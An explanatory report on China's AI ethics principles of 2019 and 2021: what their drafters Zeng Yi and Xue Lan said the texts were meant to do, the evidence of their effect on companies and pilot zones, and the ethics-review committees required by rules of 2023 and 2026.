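# What the authors of China's AI ethics principles say about their purpose and effect

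## The principles, their authors and what they were meant to do

Ethics principles for artificial intelligence (AI) are lists of values and duties, such as fairness, privacy and human control, that a government, company or research body sets out for the people who build, sell and use AI systems. Chinese expert groups issued three such texts: the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019, the Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the Governance Principles) in June 2019, and the Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the Ethical Norms) in September 2021. None of them is a law or carries a penalty.

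Much of the public explanation of the texts has come from Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who helped produce them. Zeng, an AI researcher, led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. Xue, a scholar of public policy, chairs the committee that issued the other two texts, and Zeng is a member. Both said at the time what they wanted the documents to do. It is harder to establish whether companies and officials then behaved differently, partly because the texts leave so much open to interpretation.

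### The three texts

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI development. Yang notes in *Ethical A.I. in China* that the plan already provided for a committee on AI governance. By the time Chinese groups published their own principles, there were many foreign lists. Google had issued one in June 2018, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, followed on 22 May 2019.

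The Beijing AI Principles came out on 25 May, three days after the OECD's, though some accounts give 28 May. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, led the release. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance joined it. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the alliance's members.

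The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* contains fifteen principles, each one to three sentences long: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Developers should weigh the ethical, legal and social risks of their products and "take concrete actions to reduce and avoid them". Users should know enough to run a system as its designers intended. On governance, the drafters urge caution over applications that may have a huge effect on employment, and they encourage research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that would match or exceed people in all areas. The drafters evidently thought the principles needed more detail. Under the title "Subdivision and Implementation", they wrote that people in the various fields of application should consider "further formulating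 more specific and detailed guidelines", and that implementation "should also be actively promoted". They did not say who should write the guidelines or by when.

They called the document "an initiative", and it has no higher legal standing than that. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) pointed out that the State Council had neither written nor endorsed the document. But the science ministry backs the academy, and TechNode thought it very likely that the ministry had approved the text for publication.

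The Governance Principles followed on 17 June 2019 and are more closely tied to government. They were issued by the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (the Expert Committee), which the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up earlier that year. The committee's English name varies between sources, and its own English version of the principles uses "National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence". That version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is addressed to "all stakeholders concerned with AI development". The eight principles cover harmony between people and machines, fairness, sharing the benefits of AI widely, privacy, safe and controllable systems, the responsibilities of developers and users, collaboration across disciplines and borders, and agile governance. Agile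 governance means looking for problems and resolving them promptly as the technology develops, and adjusting regulatory mechanisms along the way. Xue has since developed a fuller theory of agile governance.

Some of the language is stern, such as the statement that illegal collection of personal information "should be strictly prohibited", but the committee attached no sanction to it. The committee also called for "AI accountability mechanisms" but did not create any in the text. Technology Times reported that Zhang Xu, a ministry official, said the principles had gained consensus through online suggestion boxes, expert reviews and consultation with various parties.

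More than two years later, on 25 September 2021, the same committee published the Ethical Norms. According to their opening sentence, they are meant "to refine and implement" the Governance Principles, raise ethical awareness across society and guide responsible research, development and application. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an English copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, has 25 articles. Six basic requirements apply to everyone. Eighteen more specific ones are divided among four groups: those who manage AI (which includes making policy and law, allocating resources and carrying out inspections), those who research and develop it, those who supply it and those who use it.

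This text is much more concrete than either text of 2019. A supplier must tell users that a product contains AI and give them a simple way to leave the AI mode. People must be able to suspend an AI system at any time. Developers should "strengthen ethics review" (checking a project against ethical criteria before or while it runs) when they collect data and design algorithms. Officials must not misuse their power to infringe the rights of citizens and organisations. However, the article on ethics review does not specify who conducts the review or what happens if a project fails it.

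The last three articles deal with implementation. The Expert Committee explains the norms and guides their application. Ministries, companies, universities and associations "may formulate more specific ethical norms". This resembles the Beijing clause on subdivision but is slightly firmer, because it names the bodies that might do the work. The norms took effect on the day of publication and are open to revision. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated them, observed that they contain no method of enforcement and no punishments (CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021)). The OECD's policy database classes them as active and non-binding (*Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*). AGORA lists them as a proposal not yet enacted, which seems to conflict with the article on their entry into force. The OECD's label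 fits better because the norms have applied as guidance since 2021.

The effects of the Ethical Norms are difficult to isolate for two reasons. First, several articles restate existing legal duties, such as not stealing or leaking personal data, so a company that complies may simply be obeying the law. Second, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) distinguished three Chinese approaches to governing AI at the time. The Cyberspace Administration of China was writing rules for online algorithms, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology was developing tools to test and certify "trustworthy AI", and the science ministry was establishing ethics principles and review boards inside companies and research institutions. A Chinese firm that changed its practices after 2021 could have been responding to any of the three.

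### Who sat on the Expert Committee

Sources disagree about the size of the committee. New America's *Translation* (2019), published the same day as the Governance Principles, names seven members. Five held academic posts: Xue at Tsinghua University, Zeng at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Li Renhan at Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun at Peking University and Gao Qiqi at the East China University of Political Science and Law. The other two were company executives, Yin Qi of the computer-vision firm Megvii and Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com.

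Yang's list for the first meeting, on 26 March 2019, adds the investor Kai-Fu Lee as an eighth expert and also includes Li Meng of the science ministry. New America counts Lee as an outside contributor who reportedly sent written recommendations to that meeting. Seven is therefore the better figure for the original membership, and the larger numbers probably come from counting everyone who took part in the meeting.

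The two executives on the committee matter more than the head count because they came from companies that the Governance Principles addressed. Their involvement may have made the text more practical, and it may also have made it milder, but we can't tell from the wording alone. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019), an article in the state-run *China Daily*, described the committee as experts from universities and research institutions, so its readers would not have known to ask about company influence. Zhou has since moved into research and by July 2025 was directing the Shanghai AI Lab.

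Xue was already dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua when he took the chair. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Who they are* (2025) lists him as still holding both positions and as a counsellor of the State Council. Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), and has advised the United Nations and UNESCO on AI. Because Zeng worked on both 2019 texts, their similarities are not evidence that two separate groups reached the same view.

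### What the authors said the texts were for

Both men hold posts in state institutions, and much of what they said at the launches reached the public through state media: the news agency Xinhua, the broadcaster CGTN and *China Daily*. The quotations are short and come from launch-day coverage that shows little sign of hard questioning. They are good evidence of the purposes the authors wanted to declare, but weaker evidence of private motives. They cannot show results because there were none yet.

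Xue said in June 2019 that the Governance Principles should better coordinate the development of AI with its governance and keep the technology secure, controllable and reliable. China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles* credits this account to Xinhua. Xue's summary closely follows the document's preamble and is too general to test. The authors were more specific elsewhere, and their remarks point to four different aims.

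One purpose of the principles was to guide developers. Zeng told *China Daily* that many AI scientists and engineers have no training in judging the long-term social and economic impact of what they make, and that more education for developers and the public was "the key" to carrying out the principles. In a 2021 interview on the website of Schwarzman College, Xue said that the principles and norms give companies a fairly clear standard, which lets them keep developing along a healthy path. Strong evidence of this guidance would be a product that a company altered, delayed or dropped because of the texts. A company policy that cites them is an earlier and weaker sign, but Xue was already including such policies among the results in 2020, in Yicai Global's *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*.

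Xue said in the same 2021 interview that the texts also offer government departments a usable criterion. Two years earlier, Li Renhan had urged AI experts to work with legislators and entrepreneurs on timely rules. A CGTN report by Liu (2019) went further and called the principles "the basis for future legislation", but those are the reporter's words, not Xue's or Zeng's. Evidence of success here would be later regulations that adopted the committee's concepts, or an official who relied on them to decide a case. Resemblance between the texts and a later rule is not quite enough, because the ministry that set up the committee also writes rules, and both could draw on the same earlier policy.

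Xue gave his most candid explanation in 2021, when he said that new technologies always run into problems. If people ignore the small ones, he said, they can pile up into large ones, until the whole of society opposes the technology and it can develop no further. He compared innovation and governance to two wheels that together drive AI forward. In his view, ethical rules protect both the public and the industry's future, and the two aims don't conflict. But public trust in AI, which surveys can measure, could rise because a reassuring document exists, even if no product has changed. A fair test of the principles would also check whether anyone caught the small problems early, as Xue wanted.

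The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* described the Ethical Norms as in line with Beijing's efforts to rein in large technology companies. One article of the norms forbids firms to use data or platform monopolies to disrupt competition. Xue, however, presented the norms as helpful to business.

The remaining audience was abroad, and Zeng addressed it most often. He told Xinhua that the Beijing AI Principles expressed the position and vision of the group behind them and its "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". He called the Governance Principles an initiative and a commitment that China's AI development makes to the world. He also told *China Daily* that some 40 countries and international organisations had already published guidelines, and that it was "crucial for China to be a part of the conversation". *China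 issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) reports that Xue used the launch to deny a foreign suspicion that lax regulation explained China's rapid progress in AI.

The drafting shows the same concern with readers abroad. In New America's translation from the Chinese, the preamble to the Governance Principles refers to economically, socially and ecologically sustainable development; the committee's own English version refers instead to the "UN sustainable development goals". The English version also says that the governance of AI should be "adaptive and inclusive", a phrase with no counterpart in the Chinese text as Sun Yat-sen University (2024) reproduces it. Publicity also influenced where the committee released the Ethical Norms. Xue told the interviewer that it chose the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, because the forum was influential worldwide and the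 message would probably spread best from there.

This kind of aim is the easiest of the four to reach, because a well-written document can achieve it without help from any company or regulator. Less than three weeks after the Beijing AI Principles were released, a TechNode commentary complained that they lacked concrete steps, but still took their publication in English as an invitation to open discussion and said the world should welcome China's contribution. It would take years to see whether the principles had guided developers and officials, and would require evidence from inside companies and ministries.

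## Company policies, training and local trials: the effects the authors claim

About a year after the Expert Committee issued the Governance Principles, Xue told Yicai Global that they were already having an effect. He said that they had attracted much public attention and international recognition, and that more AI companies had released internal management policies based on them. In the same interview, he complained about how Chinese AI companies handled personal data.

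The article is dated 12 June 2020 but probably appeared on 12 July. Xue gave the interview at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020 Summit Online* (2020) announced for 9 to 11 July. CEIBS (2020), a Shanghai business school whose dean spoke there, confirms the conference dates.

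### Company policies

Firms were probably writing policies. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) reported in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* that companies, government bodies and research organisations in China had published ethical guidelines for AI. Huang Tiejun, a co-author, sat on the Expert Committee with Xue.

The Yicai article doesn't name the firms, so it is harder to check whether they based their policies on the Governance Principles. A policy would be good evidence if it cited the principles or copied a feature that other lists lack. A promise of fairness and privacy would be weak evidence, because a company could have found it in many other lists. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides on the German Ethics Council's website, Zeng counted at least 76 sets of AI principles worldwide by the end of October 2020.

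Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, helped produce the Governance Principles as a member of the Expert Committee, so Megvii is a poor test of their influence on other companies. According to Xinmin Weekly (2020), Yin told the same Shanghai conference that in July 2019 Megvii had become the first Chinese AI company to set up an AI governance committee. That was a month after the principles came out, which fits Xue's claim, but Yin gave a different reason. He said that AI kept coming into conflict with ethics and law, and that a company that did not clear these "time bombs" in time could be wiped out. He recalled that when Megvii first brought face recognition to finance, five years earlier, there were no industry standards or laws to follow.

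None of the committee's seven original members came from SenseTime, another computer-vision company. In June 2020, a few weeks before Xue's interview, SenseTime published a code of ethics with a research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The company describes the code as twelve principles drawn up with reference to the UN Sustainable Development Goals. That reference doesn't show where the code came from, because the English version of the Governance Principles invokes the same goals.

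On its web page *Ethical and Responsible AI*, SenseTime gives its purpose as "to promote the healthy development of the new AI generation". Nearly the same phrase appears in the preamble to the English text of the Governance Principles that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (2019) published. This might suggest a link, but the science ministry also used the phrase in an August 2019 notice about local AI trials, so SenseTime may have picked up the official language of the time.

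The contents list of SenseTime's *平衡发展的 AI 伦理观* (2021), a report on "balanced" AI ethics, includes "agile governance", the eighth of the Governance Principles, under the principle of controllable technology. This is a closer match, but SenseTime released the report in November 2021, sixteen months after Xue's interview, so it cannot support what he said in 2020.

SenseTime has kept up this work. In the foreword to its 2025 ethics handbook for staff and partners, *商汤科技AI伦理与治理*, vice-president Zhang Wang calls ethics governance an integral part of strategy and daily operations, and a foundation of competitiveness and brand trust. Zhang does not mention the Governance Principles or the Ethical Norms there. Both companies did what Xue said companies were doing, at about the right time, but the evidence that his committee's text influenced them is only circumstantial.

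Xue gave no example of recognition abroad either. In the same article, Gao Qiqi, another committee member, said that the international community had not yet reached a consensus on AI governance. Zeng's slides on a German website are a sign of foreign interest, but not evidence that another country has adopted the principles.

A year on, the committee's chair could point to new policies but still thought that firms were collecting too much user data. He said Chinese AI companies had done well at applying the technology, but they should take as little user data as possible and protect the data they already held more strictly. Respect for privacy is one of the eight Governance Principles. He also appealed to the companies' self-interest, saying users would think better of products that took less data from them. He expected the government to legislate and regulate as well.

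Xue has since become blunter. In a July 2026 *People's Daily* interview, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), he said it was unacceptable for large-model companies to push society along "with no say in where they lead". He also said they should not be the only ones to get the wealth that AI creates. When he described how China deals with new problems, he credited how quickly it brings in laws and regulations. He did not mention the Governance Principles or company policies.

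### Pilot zones, a public platform and a university course

In an October 2020 interview for *National Science Review* (Jia's *Yi Zeng* (2020)), Zeng described other ways of putting the principles into practice. He said that 11 places, Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen among them, had the science ministry's approval as pilot zones and were to adapt the principles and rules for governing AI to local needs. A pilot zone is a city, or occasionally a county, where the ministry supports trials of AI technology and policy.

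China's Ministry of Science and Technology mostly used its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) to ask cities to demonstrate AI in fields from farming to urban management, build networks and computing facilities, and try out policies on matters such as data protection, intellectual property and tax. Cities were also to run long-term social experiments that recorded how AI affected behaviour, jobs and incomes. To apply for a pilot zone, a city normally needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan.

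The ministry issued these guidelines ten weeks after the Governance Principles, but the guidelines mention neither the principles nor ethics. The ministry named members of the Expert Committee among the experts who would vet each city's plan. This gave the committee a chance to press for local principles, but a city could win approval without writing any.

Local documents differ in how much attention they give to governance. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设国家新一代人工智能创新发展试验区实施方案* (2020), the city's plan for its pilot zone, opens with industrial aims such as mastering core technologies and building brands. Shenzhen and Shanghai came closer to what Zeng had described, but not until 2022. Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022) has seven chapters, one of which covers governance principles and measures. Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022)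 lists "people-centred" development and "technology for good" as principles, alongside innovation and market leadership, and includes agile governance in its goal. Both are binding local regulations, which the Expert Committee could not issue. Their main purpose, as their titles indicate, is to promote the AI industry.

The number of zones has grown since Zeng spoke. Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021) reports that vice-minister Li Meng put it at 17 in December 2021. *China plans 18 AI hubs to spur socioeconomic development* (2023), a *China Daily* article from May 2023 carried by Asia News Network, gives 18 "hubs" in its headline. If these hubs are the same zones, 18 seems to be the latest figure, slightly below the ministry's target of about 20 by 2023. These counts don't show how many zones wrote ethical rules.

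Zeng also presented the Beijing AI Principles as part of this local work. He said that Beijing, as the first pilot zone, had been working on "technical groundings" of the Governance Principles and had released its own text through the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. But his slides date the Beijing AI Principles to three weeks before the Governance Principles. The two may well have been drafted side by side, but the earlier text cannot be an effect of the later one. The pilot zone is older than both. *The timeline and key priorities for establishing China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence* dates it to 20 February 2019 and gives its priority as open AI platforms and uses for the technology. Zeng did mention one project that could count as technical follow-up, a platform for data privacy and safe machine learning that Beijing was setting up with universities and companies,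 including Megvii.

He also wanted public service platforms for AI ethics, and offered AI Governance Online as a model. He said anyone should be able to use such a site, both to evaluate AI work for ethical risks and for education and training. He raised the idea when Jia asked whether AI projects should have to pass review boards like those in medicine, and he saw it as a complement to ethics committees. He gave no figures for users or for projects that changed after an evaluation, so it's impossible to judge how much the platform achieved.

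On teaching, Zeng could cite a specific course, "Philosophy and Ethics of AI", which the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences started in the summer of 2018. By October 2020 it was about to run a fourth version. More than 80% of the participants came from engineering schools and the rest from humanities and management, which was the right audience for his purpose. But the course began before any of the three texts existed, so it was not a result of them.

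He acknowledged that much remained to be done, telling Jia that AI experts and practitioners mostly train as information technology engineers and that "almost all of them have little training experience in ethics". This was his impression, and he cited no survey. It still deserves weight because he had jointly led the drafting of both 2019 texts and so had good reason to report progress. His slides from the same period give an example of what can go wrong. When some food-delivery riders went faster, the planning algorithm applied the faster pace to the others, and those who fell behind lost money. He wrote that the system did not understand that speeding could kill the riders.

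More courses might not have helped those riders. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports interviews with engineers who recognised such risks but lacked the authority or incentives to act on them, though the interviews were not specifically about China.

### The gene-editing survey

Xue's doubts about declarations go further than Zeng's remark about training. He set them out at a forum on the ethics of new technologies, which a Chinese science journal printed as *认识及应对新兴技术带来的伦理问题* (2021). Using gene editing as his example, he said that researchers had published 7 papers on it in 2012 and 2,750 in 2018, and that the authors numbered more than 36,000, at over 3,600 universities and institutes in 92 countries.

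In a survey of these authors, about 40% had never heard of the 60-odd declarations that various bodies had issued on gene editing, and only about 20% had really studied them. Some 30% of those who replied agreed that scientists should pause gene editing, more than 50% disagreed and 14% were neutral. Xue took this split as a sign that many researchers had not thought deeply about the question. That conclusion is doubtful, since people can think hard about a moratorium and still disagree.

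Xue said the response rate was low but gave no figure. People who care about ethics are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire on the subject, so the true share who had never heard of the declarations may be higher than 40%.

Traditionally, he said, a group of eminent scientists in Western countries met and drew up a declaration or code, and everyone else followed it. He argued that this no longer worked because there were so many more researchers, in so many countries and with such different values, and he added that AI had similar problems. At the time, he chaired a committee that had issued one list of principles and would soon issue a longer one. He recommended franker dialogue, a larger role for scientific bodies, international governance with room for companies and developing countries, and more ethics education for researchers.

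The comparison shows that a field can produce dozens of declarations that many of its own researchers never read, but it doesn't show how many Chinese AI engineers know the Governance Principles. The survey covered people in 92 countries who had published scientific papers, whereas many AI engineers work for companies and may follow an internal rule without knowing where it came from. They might therefore comply more than a survey of awareness would suggest. But medical researchers have long had compulsory ethics review, and Zeng thought that AI engineers had hardly any ethical training, so awareness in AI could be lower. Gong Ke, then head of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, told the same forum that the federation had compared many sets of AI principles and found them extremely similar. An engineer could therefore know the ideas well without having seen the Chinese text.

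No public survey seems to have asked Chinese AI developers the question that the gene-editing researchers answered. The nearest evidence comes from interviews and comparisons with the United States. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review, summarises a 2023 study by Di in which American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more optimistic and saw the technology as a way to narrow income gaps between regions. The reviewers read this as low awareness of responsible AI, but the optimism may have another explanation, since sharing the benefits of AI widely is one of the Governance Principles. *Navigating ethical boundaries* (Di and Nishikawa, 2025) draws on interviews with 98 technology workers in the two countries. Some went along with the market, some compromised their own ethics,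 and some upheld ethical guidelines while criticising them. At least some of these workers therefore knew guidelines well enough to criticise them, but the study did not measure how many had heard of the Chinese principles.

### Zeng's support for a pause

Unlike the gene-editing researchers, who mostly opposed a moratorium in their own field, Zeng supported one in AI. In March 2023 he signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, calling for a pause of at least six months in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Shen (2023) asked him why in *对话曾毅*, an interview for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*.

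Zeng replied that AI companies were all working on large models, but very few people were talking about how to prevent the risks. He said developers had started experimenting too aggressively and before anyone was ready. He thought six months of preparation would be much better than none, but not long enough to consider the risks fully and guard against them.

He was speaking of AI companies in general, and this was again an impression. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the progress Xue reported three years earlier. If companies had made risk prevention part of their internal policies, one would expect to hear about it when they released their most powerful products. Perhaps the policies firms wrote in 2020, when face recognition was the main worry, barely covered large language models.

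Zeng still supported principles, and told Shen that society needed ethical principles, norms and legislation, as well as technical ways to put them into effect. But he was disappointed with what AI was being used for. He said that most of the work on sustainable development was in education and health, where the economic returns were clearer, and that AI was contributing very little on biodiversity, climate change or fairness. In 2020 he had told Jia that support for the UN goals particularly distinguished the Governance Principles from other lists.

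## Ethics committees as a way to apply the principles

A principle such as fairness is too general to settle whether an engineer should release a particular product. Someone has to apply it to the case, and an ethics committee is one way to do that. The food-delivery algorithm in Zeng's slides, which held all riders to the pace of the fastest, is an example of such a case.

A committee would first have to turn "be fair" into a question about this product, such as what happens to a rider who keeps to the speed limit. It needs members who understand the algorithm, others who know labour law, and preferably someone the company does not employ. They need to see the data and test results themselves, because the product team's summary may leave out problems. They also need to see them before the launch, when engineers can still change how the system sets deadlines fairly easily. Afterwards, riders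 may already have been hurt, and the company has income to protect. Finally, the committee must be able to hold the product back until the engineers fix it, because managers can ignore advice.

### Zeng's answer and the experience of medicine

In the October 2020 interview for *National Science Review*, Jia asked Zeng whether every AI project should have to pass a review board like those in medical research. Without answering yes or no, Zeng said that "in theory" people should promote the idea of an AI ethics committee, which he described as a service to education, academia and industry. He said a committee could not guarantee that every experiment or product was free of problems, but could help to avoid many specific and unintended risks.

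Zeng thought a committee would be more useful if its members worked on projects with the technical staff. A member who sits with the engineers can learn of a risky design before anyone builds it, but may be reluctant to block a project they helped shape. Zeng said this cooperation was already happening in Chinese institutions, universities and companies, but he didn't name any. He also didn't say whether a committee should be able to stop a project.

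He was stricter elsewhere in the interview. He said AI industries were using many unreliable models, and he wanted a mechanism to evaluate AI services for safety and security before anyone deployed them. He hoped for more self-regulation, but also called the government's "top-down design and execution" essential. So by "service" he probably did not mean something companies could ignore. He seems to have wanted checks but not to have decided who would enforce them.

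In *Research ethics*, a round table that Jia (2020) recorded for the same journal, Zeng explained why the medical model does not fully fit AI. He said that life scientists have guidelines to follow when they do experiments, whereas AI ethics matters throughout research, development and application. Regulators therefore have to deal with products as well as researchers. A board that approved a research plan but did not follow the project afterwards would miss any harm that appeared only after the public began using the product.

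Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the round table that regulating AI "cannot just stay on the abstract ethical norms". He wanted assurance on specific points, such as whether an algorithm was interpretable and transparent, before AI came into wide use. When the chair, the neurobiologist Mu-ming Poo, then asked about AI in China, Zeng pointed to the Expert Committee and its Governance Principles, which are general norms of the kind Duan thought insufficient on their own.

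Poo warned that there would probably be more ethical breaches without rigorous supervision and strict punishment. The biomedical participants supported him. Qiu Renzong, a bioethicist, said the health ministry had detailed rules on ethics review but had not enforced them effectively, and that some people avoided them because of conflicts of interest. Zhai Xiaomei, also a bioethicist, said committees sometimes evaded their duty to supervise and more often were unable to fulfil it. Sun Qiang, who led a monkey-cloning programme, said reviews of animal experiments were easy to pass and some committees were not qualified to carry them out. None of them cited figures, but they had first-hand knowledge of these committees.

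They also discussed He Jiankui, the scientist who produced gene-edited babies in 2018. Jia said the ethics board of the Shenzhen hospital where two babies were born had approved the work, and that its members apparently did not know enough about genome editing. Duan agreed that a local hospital should not review such advanced research. But investigators in Guangdong province had reported in January 2019 that He forged the ethics approval. If they were right, a better-informed board would not have helped much, because He bypassed it.

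The participants wanted someone to check the committees themselves. Zhai said that medium- and high-risk research would soon also need approval from a provincial, municipal or ministerial committee. Sun called for outside certification and for follow-up after approval. Duan hoped a new national ethics committee would help, though he accepted that it could not close every loophole.

### Megvii's committee

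By then Megvii already had the governance committee that Yin Qi called a first in China. Xinmin Weekly reported that he told the 2020 Shanghai conference the company's approach in its early years had been to develop and govern at the same time. Now that face recognition was part of daily life, he thought one of the most important questions was who held the rights to images of people's faces. He said Megvii had started from its actual products and done a lot of work on what this meant for contracts and legal disputes.

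A committee could usefully decide this sort of question, but Yin described no case that the committee had decided, and an outside account from the following year is discouraging. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes a committee meant to oversee Megvii's own AI principles. The committee reportedly made recommendations to the board of directors, based on internal investigations and a whistleblowing procedure. But one of the international members whom the company listed said he had never joined, and MERICS could not tell what changes, if any, the committee had made.

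One member's absence doesn't prove that the others did nothing. The way the committee reportedly worked is more worrying. Investigations and whistleblowing usually begin after someone has noticed a problem, so they are a poor way to examine a product before launch. The committee could also only make recommendations, which left the decision to directors with a commercial interest in the product. If this description is right, the committee would have struggled to help the delivery riders even with every seat filled.

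At the forum on new technologies where Xue discussed gene editing, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said the company's leadership had set up a larger structure, with a main committee and six working groups on matters such as safety and fairness. He said that management had to take part. This is closer to Zeng's idea of working with technical teams, but Horvitz did not mention a product that the committee had stopped either.

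In 2021, MERICS counted Megvii among the few Chinese companies with an ethics committee. In April 2023, lawyers at the firm Han Kun wrote that many AI companies had begun to set up ethics committees voluntarily. Committees had probably become more common, though neither source gives a number.

### What the 2026 Review Measures require

Ethics committees became compulsory for part of the AI field in December 2023, when general rules on ethics review in science, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), came into force. Organisations working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must have a committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas.

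The 2026 Review Measures adapt these general rules to AI. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported on 3 April that ten government departments had issued them. The final Chinese text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*, is dated 20 March. It covers AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

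Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a commentary with an unofficial translation, states that all universities, research institutions and companies developing AI must establish ethics committees. This is probably too broad, because Article 9 requires them to do so in line with the 2023 rules, which require committees only for sensitive research. The August 2025 draft, translated by CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required committees only in organisations "with the necessary prerequisites", so a firm might have avoided this duty by saying it lacked staff or money. Under the final version, an organisation that has no committee, or whose committee is not capable of the review, must send projects that need review to an outside service centre.

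Under the general rules, a committee has at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the organisation. The rules do not set a minimum number of outsiders, so one or two may be enough. At least five members must attend a full review meeting, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present. The organisation must provide staff and money and protect the committee's independence, which may be difficult to do when the committee is reviewing the organisation's main product.

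The project leader applies to the committee. In the application, the leader explains how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system and who is likely to use it. The leader also submits a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the ethical requirements. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, send it back for revision and another review, or reject it. (Geopolitechs translates the second option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese means that the committee must review the project again.) An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal.

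Two committee members can carry out a simplified review of projects that pose no more than everyday risk. After approving a project, the committee checks it again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end it. This power, which Megvii's committee seems to have lacked, partly addresses Zeng's point about the whole life cycle. But the process depends on project leaders recognising that their work needs review, which is harder without the ethics training that Zeng found lacking.

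The departments also narrowed the risk assessment. The draft required applicants to assess risks from "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology, but the final text mentions only risks from its expected application. Zeng had told Jia that committees were essential to prevent misuse and abuse, so the final text falls short of what he wanted on this point. A careful committee can still ask about misuse, but a company has less reason to raise it first.

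Some projects need a second opinion. The industry ministry's explanation, published in April 2026, lists three kinds:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications able to mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where there are risks to safety or health.

The general rules had already listed all three in 2023. After the organisation's own committee approves such a project, a local authority or ministry appoints at least five experts to re-examine it. Members of the original committee may not take part. The experts have 30 days, and in most cases there are further checks at least every six months. This is much like the layered system Zhai described for medical research. The final text also bars a service centre from both reviewing and re-examining the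 same project, a safeguard the draft lacked.

A project can skip the re-examination if regulators already register or approve it under the rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and if that check covers ethics. The ministry says this exception lightens the burden on companies. It could apply to many of the most widely used systems, since recommendation apps and public chatbots fall under those rules. The other regulators will determine whether those systems still get a serious ethical examination.

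The Measures set no fines, and Article 32 leaves punishment to existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The general rules list the offences, which include forging an approval, starting a project without one and going beyond what the committee approved. Committee members are also liable if they abuse their position or neglect their duties. This partly meets what Poo asked for, but a company can't easily tell from the Measures what fine it would face for skipping review.

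Organisations must register their committees on a national platform and submit annual reports. These reports could show how often committees reject or change projects, which would be better evidence than a count of committees. The rules require organisations to publish their review procedures, but not their decisions.

### How close the criteria are to the authors' texts

Neither the Measures nor the ministry's explanation mentions the Expert Committee's Governance Principles or Ethical Norms. The Measures cite the law on scientific and technological progress, a 2022 policy document on the ethics of science and technology, and the 2023 general rules. But the criteria that committees must apply are very similar to those in the two texts.

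| Criterion in the Measures | What the committee checks | Basic requirement in the Ethical Norms | Nearest Governance Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | The project's value, and whether its benefits justify its risks | Advance human well-being | Harmony and human-friendliness |
| Fairness | Choice of training data; protection against bias and "algorithmic exploitation" | Promote fairness | Fairness and justice |
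| Controllability and trustworthiness | Robustness, users' ability to intervene, emergency plans | Ensure controllability and trustworthiness | Safety and controllability |
| Transparency | Disclosure of purpose, logic and risks | No separate requirement | No separate principle |
| Traceable responsibility | Records of data and models; qualifications of staff | Strengthen responsibility | Shared responsibility |
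| Privacy | Protection of private data during collection, storage and use | Protect privacy and security | Respect for privacy |

Five of the six criteria each match one of the six basic requirements in the Ethical Norms. In the Measures, the remaining requirement, to improve ethical literacy, becomes a matter of public education and training. The check on "algorithmic exploitation" could cover the delivery riders' problem, which the word "fairness" alone might not bring to mind.

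The Measures and the Ethical Norms share wording as well as themes. Article 3 of the Measures sets out seven principles, and the first five repeat the 2023 general rules word for word. The two added for AI are protecting privacy and security (保护隐私安全) and ensuring controllability and trustworthiness (确保可控可信). Both phrases appear, in the same order, in the science ministry's summary of the Norms. The 2025 draft of the Measures did not list privacy as a principle or as a separate review criterion, so the departments added it later.

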